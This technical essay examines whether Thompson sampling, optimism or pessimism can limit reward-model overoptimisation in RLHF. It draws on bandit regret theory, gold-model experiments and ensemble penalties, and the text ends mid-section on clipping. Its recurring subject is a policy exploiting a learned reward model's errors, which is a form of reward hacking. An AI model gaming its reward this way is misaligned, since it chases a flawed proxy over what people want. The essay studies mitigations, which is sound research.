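# Thompson sampling, optimism and pessimism when optimising a learned reward model: can randomisation limit overoptimisation in RLHF?

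## Overoptimisation, over-conservatism and four ways to treat an uncertain reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. People cannot judge every response produced during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and scores some responses wrongly. If training ignores these errors, the language model tends to exploit them, but avoiding every response with a doubtful score can exclude good ones.

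Thompson sampling handles this kind of uncertainty by drawing one plausible reward function at random and acting as if it were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to 1933 and the design of clinical trials with two treatments. It does well in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Whether it would help in RLHF is less clear, partly because bandit research and RLHF research use "conservative" for nearly opposite problems.

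### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model already trained on example responses. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every response y for each prompt x. The starting model, called the reference policy or π_ref, generates two responses to each of many prompts, and a labeller marks the better one.

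Most of this work gets from marks to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. In the notation of Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, the true reward r(x, y) is the quality that the reward model should predict, and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Two responses of equal reward each win half of their comparisons. A reward lead of 1 wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The fitted network also returns a score with no measure of its uncertainty, so a 2.1 backed by thousands of similar comparisons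 looks the same as a 2.1 for a kind of response that no labeller ever saw.

The last step adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the reward model's score r̂, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

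This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and, for each prompt, the expression becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π̂), where

π̂(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first piece does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π̂. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). Real training only approaches this solution, through many small updates, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The formula is still a good guide to what errors do. If the reward model overrates a response by 3β, that response's odds against an accurately rated rival rise about twentyfold.

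### The gold-model experiment of 2022

Researchers had often seen this training go too far, but they had seldom measured how far, because human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these pairs. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

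The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fitted data up to n = 60,000.

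Gao and colleagues link the constants a and b to two kinds of error. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the score would partly select for noise. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. The constant a reflects this effect. They attribute the fall, which b governs, mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

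Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from the reward model's size. More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that they all improved, but four passes over the same comparisons helped less than four times as many comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than the smaller policy did, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

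They found no clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that score by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence at which optimisation should stop grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going further risks overoptimisation. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

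Experiments with a gold model also cannot show every kind of failure. Human labellers sometimes prefer a response that only looks right, but the labels in these experiments are correct by definition or, in the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues, wrong only at random.

### One prompt, two responses, four treatments

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of a tax rule. The policy might give a short plain summary, a style that appears in hundreds of the training comparisons, or a long dialogue between two imaginary taxpayers, a style that appears in two or three. The reward model scores the dialogue slightly higher, but that difference deserves little trust because it rests on so few comparisons. The dialogue may be excellent, or the reward model may overrate it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a simpler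 version of this case, with two actions that have nearly equal estimated rewards but different uncertainties, to show that ordinary RLHF ignores uncertainty.

The doubt about the dialogue is epistemic uncertainty, the sort that more data would remove. There are four common ways to treat it.

Greedy optimisation, which standard RLHF uses, takes only the central estimates into account, so the dialogue scores slightly higher. Optimism raises each estimate according to its uncertainty, which puts the dialogue well ahead. In RLHF, this usually means adding an exploratory bonus to the training objective. Pessimism lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty, which puts the summary ahead. A common version trains several reward models separately and marks a response down where their scores differ.

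Thompson sampling draws one reward function from the posterior, the distribution over reward functions that remain plausible given the data, and acts as if it were correct. In some draws the dialogue is far better than the summary and in others far worse, so over many draws each response is chosen about half the time.

In a numerical example from Russo and colleagues, a learner has tried two options a thousand times each, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third only a handful of times, with an expected success rate of 0.4. A greedy learner takes the first option and will probably keep taking it forever. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are the probabilities, given the data, that each is the best. It sometimes tries the third option, which might be the best, but practically never the second, which is clearly worse than the first.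 Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of random exploration can also lead to faster learning than computationally tractable optimistic methods.

An RLHF policy assigns a probability to each response rather than choosing a single one. In the formula above, the reward function determines how much probability each response gains or loses, and the four treatments differ in which reward function they use.

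### What "over-conservative" means

Optimism in bandits and uncertainty penalties in RLHF are both called over-conservative, but the term means something different in each case. So the fact that Thompson sampling beats optimism in bandits doesn't imply that it should beat uncertainty penalties in RLHF.

In the bandit literature, "conservative" describes confidence bounds. An optimistic learner picks the option with the largest sum of estimated reward and a multiple of the width of its confidence interval. When rewards depend on an option's features in a non-linear way, theorists can construct only coarse intervals. Vaswani, Mehrabian and colleagues (2019), in *Old Dog Learns New Tricks*, describe these as "often too conservative in practice", meaning wider than the data require. Conservative bounds therefore make an optimistic learner explore too much, because the extra width keeps it returning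 to options that the evidence has already ruled out.

In RLHF, an over-conservative policy gives up true reward by avoiding good but uncertain responses. Pessimistic methods subtract the uncertainty from the estimated reward, so an interval that is too wide keeps the policy on familiar answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, warn of this problem with the strictest kind of pessimism, which gives each response the lowest score from several reward models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, trace part of the problem to penalising each response separately. The worst cases for two responses may come from different reward functions, and perhaps no single plausible function scores both so low. They prove that searching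 for the worst single reward function is less pessimistic.

The KL penalty can also restrain a policy too much, because it penalises distance from the reference policy regardless of how uncertain the reward model is. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues had to raise the KL coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which lowered the gold score considerably. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without the KL penalty than with it, but that removing the penalty with an ordinary reward model led the policy to exploit that model.

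Pessimistic penalties are meant to reduce overoptimisation, but they cause over-conservatism. Exploratory bonuses raise the reward where the reward model is most uncertain, which can worsen overoptimisation. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive both from one formula by changing a sign. When the uncertainty about a response is symmetric, the optimistic and pessimistic rewards are equally far above and below the mean. They recommend the pessimistic version to guard against exploitation of the reward model.

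Using Thompson sampling in RLHF can therefore mean replacing either a bonus or a penalty for uncertainty with random draws. Replacing a bonus means that uncertain responses no longer have their rewards systematically raised. If the draws replace a penalty instead, those rewards are no longer systematically lowered, which should ease over-conservatism but may allow overoptimisation to return. Bandit theory offers evidence for replacing a bonus, and such evidence does not carry over to replacing a penalty.

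### Fixed data and continuing feedback

Much also depends on whether anyone will label the trained policy's responses. In offline RLHF, the preference data are fixed before training starts. In online RLHF, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, labellers compare them, and the reward model learns from these comparisons.

If the data are fixed and the reward model overrates the taxpayers' dialogue, nothing corrects the score, and the finished policy produces the dialogue too often. The risk then depends on coverage, meaning how well the preference data include the responses that a policy would give. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of proofs about how much data a learner needs, makes the general point that an online learner creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline learner has only the coverage in its data and must protect itself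 against the gaps, usually through pessimism.

The method of Cen and colleagues makes the same contrast with a single sign. They choose the reward function r that minimises

(misfit to the preference data) − s · α · J(r),

where J(r) is the highest value that the RLHF objective could reach if r were true, and α > 0 sets the strength of the adjustment. Online, s is +1. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, the method leans towards the one that promises most, and new labels then test the promise. Offline, s is −1, and the method leans towards the one that promises least, because no test will come. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents the same rule.

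New labels correct some mistakes. Assuming, for simplicity, that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model in each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. This repairs some of the damage from unfamiliar responses but none from noise. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds with small models (a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion), adding comparisons on 1,000 instructions each round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances if each round restarted from the reference policy. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained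 in every variant. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

This kind of correction also works better for overrated responses than for underrated ones. If the reward model overrates a response, the policy produces more of it, labellers see it, and the next reward model gives it a lower score. But the policy produces less of an underrated response, so labellers may never get the chance to correct its score. A greedy learner can get stuck in this way, as with the third option in the example of Russo and colleagues. Optimism and Thompson sampling both give an underrated response some chance of being tried and corrected, but only if someone is still collecting labels.

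## Proofs for bandits: what random draws gain over optimism

Optimism and Thompson sampling both return to options that early data underrated, but they differ in how much reward they lose by trying options that turn out to be poor. Theorists have compared them mostly in bandit problems, where each method has an exact formula and the standard measure of loss is regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy over all rounds of learning.

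### One round of each method

In a linear bandit, each option, or action, is a list x of d features. Its average reward is ⟨x, θ*⟩, the sum of its features weighted by an unknown vector θ*. In every round the learner chooses an action and observes its reward plus some noise. From these observations it computes a least-squares estimate θ̂ and a matrix V, which starts small and grows by xxᵀ each time the learner chooses x. V records how much data there is in each direction, so the uncertainty about an action's reward is

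u(x) = √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x).

Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, describe both methods in this setting. With noise of standard deviation 1, one round looks like this:

| | Optimism | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function used | for each action, the most favourable θ in a confidence set around θ̂ | one θ̃ for all actions, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance V⁻¹ |
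| Action chosen | the x with the largest ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + w · u(x) | the x with the largest ⟨x, θ̃⟩ |

The multiplier w sets the size of the confidence set. For any single action x, ⟨x, θ̃⟩ is a normal draw with mean ⟨x, θ̂⟩ and standard deviation u(x). Optimism always adds w standard deviations to the estimate, while Thompson sampling adds a random number of them, which is negative half the time.

Suppose the learner has tried action A 100 times, with an average reward of 1.0, and an unrelated action B four times, with an average of 0.5. The uncertainties are about 0.1 and 0.5. With w = 2, an optimistic learner scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.5, so it chooses B. If B's average stays at 0.5, the learner tries B five times in a row before it returns to A. With w = 4, it tries B 16 times in a row, so bounds twice as wide as necessary can triple the wasted tries. Thompson sampling chooses B with a probability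 of about 16 per cent in the first round, and less often as B's poor results accumulate.

### Why optimistic bounds are too wide

The usual proof requires the confidence set to contain θ* in every direction and every round at once, so w grows roughly like √(d log n) with d features and n rounds. With 100 features and 20,000 rounds spread evenly over all directions, the standard formula gives a w of about 24, although the estimate for a typical action is off by only one or two standard deviations. Vaswani and colleagues note that worst-case confidence sets often perform poorly on typical problems. Researchers have improved results by shrinking the bonus by hand, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

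Combining several uncertain quantities makes the problem worse. Osband and Van Roy illustrate this with a choice between two roads. The high road gives a known total reward of 1. The low road has τ stages, and the traveller's posteriors for the average reward of each stage are independent and normal, each with mean zero and standard deviation ε/√τ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the low road's total has variance τ · ε²/τ = ε² and standard deviation ε, however many stages there are. An optimist who adds c standard deviations should take the low road only if cε is greater than 1. But the optimistic algorithms in the literature give each stage its own bonus of cε/√τ, for a total of cε√τ.

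With ε = 0.4 and c = 2, the correct bonus is 0.8, so the traveller should stay on the high road. Over 100 stages, however, the separate bonuses add up to 8. If the low road's estimated reward stays at zero, the traveller keeps taking it until ε falls to 0.05, which requires roughly 64 times as much data. Thompson sampling takes the low road with the posterior probability that it is better, which is about 0.6 per cent for any number of stages.

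A smaller c does not solve this. Setting c = 0.2 gives the right total for 100 stages, but with a single stage the traveller would then stay on the high road even at ε = 4, when the low road has a 40 per cent chance of being better.

Separate bonuses amount to a box-shaped confidence set, with one interval for each unknown. The most favourable point in the box is the corner where every unknown is at its upper limit. If the errors are independent, the unknowns are very unlikely to all be that high, and the plausible values form something closer to an ellipsoid, which excludes the corners. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the corners overshoot by a factor of √S when an algorithm combines estimates for S states of the environment. Optimistic algorithms could use ellipsoids instead, but finding the most favourable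 point can then be computationally intractable. Thompson sampling only has to find the best action for one drawn reward function, which is no harder than solving a problem with known rewards.

Their experiments used a chain of N states, where only an unbroken run of steps to the right earns a reward. Learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for a standard optimistic algorithm and as N³ for posterior sampling.

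Osband and Van Roy also prove a general comparison. When the standard argument gives a regret bound for an optimistic algorithm, the expected regret of posterior sampling is at most twice that bound, plus 2, provided that the learner's prior correctly describes how the true problem arose. This is because the true problem and the sampled problem have the same distribution given the data. Their best values are therefore equal on average, and regret comes only from misjudging the policy that the learner follows. The result covers even optimistic algorithms that nobody has designed yet or that no computer could run. It does not show that posterior sampling has lower regret on every problem, because it compares upper bounds and averages over the prior.

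Non-linear rewards widen optimistic bounds further. When the outcome is a click or no click, a common model passes ⟨x, θ*⟩ through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which the Bradley–Terry formula also uses for preferences. Where the curve is flat, an observation gives little information about θ*. The optimistic method that Vaswani and colleagues start from therefore divides the width by the curve's smallest slope over the possible range of z. If z can reach 3, that slope is about 0.045, compared with 0.25 at z = 0. An action with z near 0 then gets a bonus more than five times as large as its own slope requires.

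### A simulation with lists of recommendations

Russo and colleagues measured how much excess optimism hurts performance in a cascading bandit, a model of a search engine or shop that shows a user an ordered list of items. The user reads down the list and clicks on the first attractive item, or leaves without clicking. The learner earns 1 for a click and has to learn which items attract clicks most often. In the main simulation, it chose 100 of 1,000 items in each of 20,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 random problems. The optimistic learner used UCB1, a standard formula for the bonus, and they also tried smaller multiples of that bonus. They gave each learner the prior that had generated the problems, then repeated the simulation with a uniform prior, which greatly overstates how attractive items are.

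| Total regret | Thompson sampling | Greedy | Standard optimism | Optimism with the best multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, lists of 100 | 71.5 | 135.4 | 1,222.8 | 115.3 |
| 50 items, lists of 10 | 183.4 | 333.7 | 711.1 | 159.6 |
| 1,000 items, lists of 100, wrong prior | 82.5 | 101.6 | 1,277.0 | 101.6 |

In the main simulation, standard optimism lost 17 times as much as Thompson sampling and nine times as much as a greedy learner that never explored on purpose. The optimistic learner valued each list as if all 100 items were as attractive as the data allowed. Thompson sampling drew each item's attractiveness separately, so high draws for some items and low draws for others largely cancelled out.

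Most of optimism's loss came from the size of its bonus. Cutting the bonus to 5 per cent of its original size reduced regret from 1,222.8 to 115.3, and with short lists the tuned version beat Thompson sampling. But the bonus was tuned on the same simulations, and its best size was different in each of the three settings. With the wrong prior, the best bonus was zero, which amounts to greedy choice. Thompson sampling needed no tuning, and the wrong prior raised its regret by only 15 per cent.

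### RandUCB: a random multiplier for the bonus

Vaswani and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called RandUCB. It keeps the optimistic formula but replaces the fixed multiplier w with a random number Z, and chooses the x with the largest

⟨x, θ̂⟩ + Z · u(x).

If Z always equals w, this is ordinary optimism. In a bandit whose actions share no features, drawing Z separately for each action from a normal distribution gives Thompson sampling. The standard version of RandUCB draws one Z per round for all actions, from a bell curve cut off below zero, so it never lowers an estimate.

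The researchers prove that its regret is at most of order d√n, up to logarithmic factors, for both linear and S-shaped rewards, the same guarantee as for optimism. The proof requires Z to exceed the full theoretical width with some fixed probability, which can be tiny.

In experiments with 100 actions and 20,000 rounds, RandUCB matched or beat Thompson sampling. The largest value of Z had a probability of one in ten million in these runs, so it was almost never drawn. Narrower distributions for Z did better in all the tests that varied the width, and allowing negative values made little difference. The practical results therefore came almost entirely from small bonuses, even though the guarantee depends on rare large ones.

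### Guarantees for every problem, with and without wider draws

If the prior is correct, Thompson sampling in a linear bandit has an average regret of order d√n, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the best any method can achieve. A bound that holds for every possible θ* is harder to prove. Hamidi and Bayati (2020) explain why in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*. If the error in θ̂ lines up with the best action x*, the estimate for x* can be too low by about √d · u(x*). A random draw moves that estimate by only about u(x*), so it rarely makes up the difference.

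Older proofs deal with this by inflating the posterior, making the standard deviation of the draws about √d times larger. A fixed share of the draws is then optimistic about the best action, so the standard argument for optimism applies. But wider draws also cause more exploration, so the bound on regret grows by the same factor of √d, which is ten with 100 features. Inflated Thompson sampling is therefore over-conservative in the same sense and for the same reason as optimism.

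Abeille and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling without inflation has regret of order d√n · log n for every θ*, provided the set of available actions is smooth and strongly convex. Roughly, the set must have a curved surface with no corners or flat sides and contain a neighbourhood of the origin. A ball qualifies, but a cube or a finite list of actions does not. For a ball, the result matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

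Curvature helps in two ways, most easily seen in a ball of radius 1. First, the best action there points in the same direction as θ*, so any random change in θ̃ changes the chosen action and gives information about a new direction. Second, the change loses little reward, because the loss grows with the square of the angle. If the draw points 0.1 radians away from θ*, the learner loses only about 0.5 per cent of the best reward. In a cube, the best action is usually a corner, and it stays the same until θ̃ changes enough to favour another corner. The theorem covers rounded shapes between a ball and a cube, but its bound grows without limit as the shape approaches a cube.

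The older proofs relied only on optimistic draws, those whose highest predicted reward is at least the true reward of the best action. Abeille and colleagues show that the other draws help as well. Even a draw that underestimates the best action usually leads to a slightly unusual choice, and the resulting reward shrinks the confidence set in some direction. A single draw may provide little information, but draws provide enough on average, though the benefit may come only many rounds later. Their proof therefore separates rounds by the chance of an optimistic draw. Where this chance is above a small threshold, about 2 per cent for normal draws, the usual argument applies. In the remaining rounds, they show that V still grows fast enough in every direction to limit the regret.

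### Traps and neglected sources of information

Thompson sampling can fail badly when an action earns less than the best action and reveals nothing. Hamidi and Bayati construct a problem with three actions, here called Pass, Probe and Best. All of Pass's features are zero, so it gives no reward and no information. The features of the other two actions come in three equal blocks. Probe has negative values in one block, and Best has the same negative values plus positive values in the other two blocks. The learner assumes that the weights in θ* average zero, but they average 0.5. With 1,600 features per block, scaled as in the paper, Probe's reward is about −20 and Best's is about +20.

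In the first round, the learner chooses Probe with probability 1/4. If it does, it observes a reward of about −20. It gives its prior and this observation equal weight, so its estimate for Probe falls to about −10. Best shares the block that Probe tested, so its estimate also falls to about −10. Later draws for Best vary around −10 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and fewer than one in a billion makes Best look better than Pass. The learner therefore almost always chooses Pass, learns nothing, and faces the same odds in the next round. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with the number of features.

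Hamidi and Bayati obtain a similar failure even when the learner is right about the average, if the rewards are less noisy than it assumes or not noisy at all. Using earlier results to choose which of two actions to try again slightly biases the estimates. Two such biases cancel out if the assumed prior and noise are correct. Otherwise a small error remains, about 0.05 per pair when there is no noise, and the estimate for an action that combines thousands of these pairs is badly wrong.

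Optimism avoids these traps because its bonus covers errors in every direction. Inflated Thompson sampling also avoids them, though it wastes effort on ordinary problems. If the draws in the example were about 70 times wider, roughly the square root of the total number of features, Best would beat Pass in nearly half of the draws.

Hamidi and Bayati also prove that much less inflation is enough when the best action keeps pointing in new directions and the learner's uncertainty is spread fairly evenly. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 new random actions per round, a method with this smaller inflation performed much more like ordinary Thompson sampling than the fully inflated version did.

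Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, gives another example in which ordinary Thompson sampling does not favour optimistic models enough. He changes the posterior to give extra weight to models that predict a high maximum reward. This is close to the online method of Cen and colleagues, except that Zhang's method still draws a model at random.

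These counterexamples use action sets that lack the required curvature, so they do not contradict the result of Abeille and colleagues. Nobody has fully worked out which action sets let ordinary Thompson sampling achieve the best dependence on d.

Thompson sampling and optimism can also both neglect an action that is poor but informative. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows this with three actions and two features. Let the true feature weights θ* be (1, 0). Action A = (1, 0) then has expected reward 1, action B = (0.99, 0.02) has 0.99, and action C = (0, 1) has 0. A and B are so similar that trying them reveals little about which is better. Each try of C adds 1 to regret, but it directly measures the second feature's weight, which determines whether A or B is better. By the paper's formula, the lowest achievable regret over a long run of n rounds is about 8 · log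 n with C available and 200 · log n without it.

A learner that uses optimism or Thompson sampling stops trying C once C is clearly not the best action, even if more tries would settle the choice between A and B. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, in a version where B depends more strongly on the second feature, an optimistic learner stops trying C too soon, and its regret exceeds the optimal regret by a factor that grows without limit as the gap between A and B shrinks. They give a shorter argument that the same holds for Thompson sampling. These results concern very long runs on particular problems, and both methods are close to optimal in the worst case.

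Russo and colleagues give a more extreme example. Exactly one of k actions gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. One further action gives a reward of at most a half, but the amount reveals which of the k actions is the good one. Thompson sampling never chooses this revealing action because it cannot be the best, and optimism never chooses it for the same reason. With k = 1,000, Thompson sampling needs about 500 tries on average to find the good action, while a single try of the revealing action would have identified it.

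### What the positive results assume

All the guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the learner observes the reward of the action it chooses in each round. These observations limit the harm from a bad draw by correcting it in later rounds. Fixed data allow no such correction, and a bound on regret over many rounds does not protect a lasting decision from one bad draw. Even with feedback, the learner needs enough remaining rounds to use what it learns. Russo and colleagues point out that a gambler with more slot machines than remaining plays does better to settle on a good machine early. The proofs also concern learners that maximise reward with no KL penalty.

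The proofs also assume that the model class contains the true reward function. In a linear bandit, some θ* must give the exact average reward of every action, and the noise must average zero. If labellers consistently reward a fault, more labels of the same kind will make the learner more certain of the wrong reward function.

Finally, Thompson sampling needs an accurate posterior. Osband and Van Roy's comparison requires a correct prior, and the trap examples show that a wrong one can do serious harm, although it did little in the cascading simulation. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so draws come from an approximation. Hamidi and Bayati cite a 2019 result by Phan and colleagues that a constant error in this approximation can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

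Approximating the posterior may work well in practice. In a simulation with 100 actions and a small two-layer network, Russo and colleagues replaced the posterior with an ensemble of separately trained networks and picked one at random each round. About 30 networks were enough for very good results, better than the best schedule of purely random exploration. Smaller ensembles behaved more greedily and were more likely to settle on a poor action too early.

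## Calculation: what a sampled reward does to the trained policy

The bandit proofs leave out the KL penalty. With this penalty, the exact solution to the RLHF objective is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). Given a posterior over rewards, this formula is enough to calculate how far each treatment of uncertainty moves the policy.

### From a distribution of rewards to a single number

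Hahami and colleagues start with a reward model that returns a distribution for each response, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of one score. They ask which single number, called the effective reward, should replace the score in the RLHF objective, and two arguments lead to different answers.

The optimistic argument treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response with reward r is "optimal". (Shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero keeps this below 1.) Since r is uncertain, the argument averages this probability over the posterior. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, then gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · E[exp(r/β)]. Comparing this with the exact solution shows that the effective reward is

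r_opt = β · log E[exp(r/β)].

The pessimistic argument imagines an opponent who can replace the posterior p with any other distribution Q, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The opponent wants the smallest possible value of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p). The best choice is to multiply p by exp(−r/β), which moves weight towards low rewards, and the minimum is

r_pess = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the posterior is normal, the average of exp(t·r) is exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β gives

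r_opt = μ + σ²/2β and r_pess = μ − σ²/2β.

The policy divides these rewards by β again before exponentiating them, so uncertainty multiplies a response's odds by exp(σ²/2β²) under optimism and divides them by the same factor under pessimism. With σ = 1, the factor is about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 3,000 when β = 0.25, so a weaker KL penalty makes both treatments far more extreme. This is partly because Hahami and colleagues, for simplicity, use the same β for the opponent's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, although the two could differ.

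They describe the optimistic reward as Bayesian-optimal, but that depends on their definition of "optimal". A Bayesian who wants to maximise the expected value of the RLHF objective would use neither formula. The objective is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior is the same objective with μ in place of r, and the greedy policy maximises that.

### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

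Coste and colleagues tried three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the pessimistic formula. When β is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change the distribution, and the effective reward is the average. When β approaches zero, changes cost nothing, so the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score. In between, the formula expands into a series,

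r_pess = μ − σ²/2β + κ₃/6β² − …,

where κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/2β. For a normal distribution this is exact, because all later terms are zero.

For other distributions the shortcut can go badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it 0. The average is 1.6, the minimum is 0 and the sample variance is 0.71.

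| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.96 |

At β = 0.1 the variance penalty pushes the effective reward far below the lowest of the ten scores, which no reweighting of those scores could do. The approximation alone causes this over-conservatism. The optimistic and pessimistic rewards are also no longer equally far from the average. At β = 0.5 the optimistic formula adds 0.29 to the average, while the pessimistic one subtracts 0.83, because the two dissenting models score far below the rest.

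Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for the usual ensembles of three to ten models, because the later terms are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, the variance estimate is off by about 71 per cent. Coste and colleagues tuned λ by experiment, which may partly compensate for variances that are too large or too small. Fixing λ at 1/2β removes that correction, so the variances have to be accurate.

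### A fresh draw at every update

Thompson sampling replaces the effective reward with a random one, and its effect depends on how long training keeps each draw. The simplest version draws a new reward function for every update, for example by picking one member of an ensemble for each batch. For a single prompt, the gradient that updates the policy is

g(r) = E[(r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) · ∇log π(y)],

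where the average is over responses y from the current policy, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the network's weights that makes y more likely. The reward appears only as a multiplier. As long as the draw does not depend on which responses the policy happened to produce, the average of g over all draws is therefore g(μ). Fresh draws give greedy optimisation of the mean reward, with noisier updates.

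Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, prove this for normally distributed noise added to each reward. The expected gradient stays the same, and the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the variance of the noise. In tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, a batch of equal rewards provides no gradient, and adding noise sped up training considerably. But when they added noise to the continuous scores of a reward model trained on human preferences, they saw no discernible effect on training speed or final performance.

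A simple model of training shows what separates a fresh draw from a lasting one. Suppose each update moves the policy's log-probabilities a fraction c of the way towards the optimum for the current draw r̃. The policy is then always the reference policy reweighted by exp(R/β), where R is a running average of the draws:

R ← (1 − c) · R + c · r̃.

With a fresh draw at every update, the standard deviation of R settles at σ · √(c/(2 − c)). For c = 0.01 this is 7 per cent of σ. That amounts to Thompson sampling from a posterior about 14 times too narrow, which is almost the same as greedy optimisation. If training keeps one draw for 100 updates, R moves 63 per cent of the way to that draw, and after 500 updates it has moved more than 99 per cent. Training therefore has to keep each draw for several times 1/c updates before the policy reflects it.

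### Clipping and normalisation

Fresh draws average out only if the gradient is linear in the reward, and two common training steps are nonlinear in it. Both occur in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage.

PPO and GRPO clip their updates. If a response has a positive advantage, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches, say, 1.2 times its value when the policy generated the batch. If the advantage is negative, training stops lowering the probability at 0.8 times that value. Noise in the reward can flip the sign of the advantage and so change which limit applies. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the policy still matches the one that generated it, so it matters mainly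 when training reuses a batch several times.

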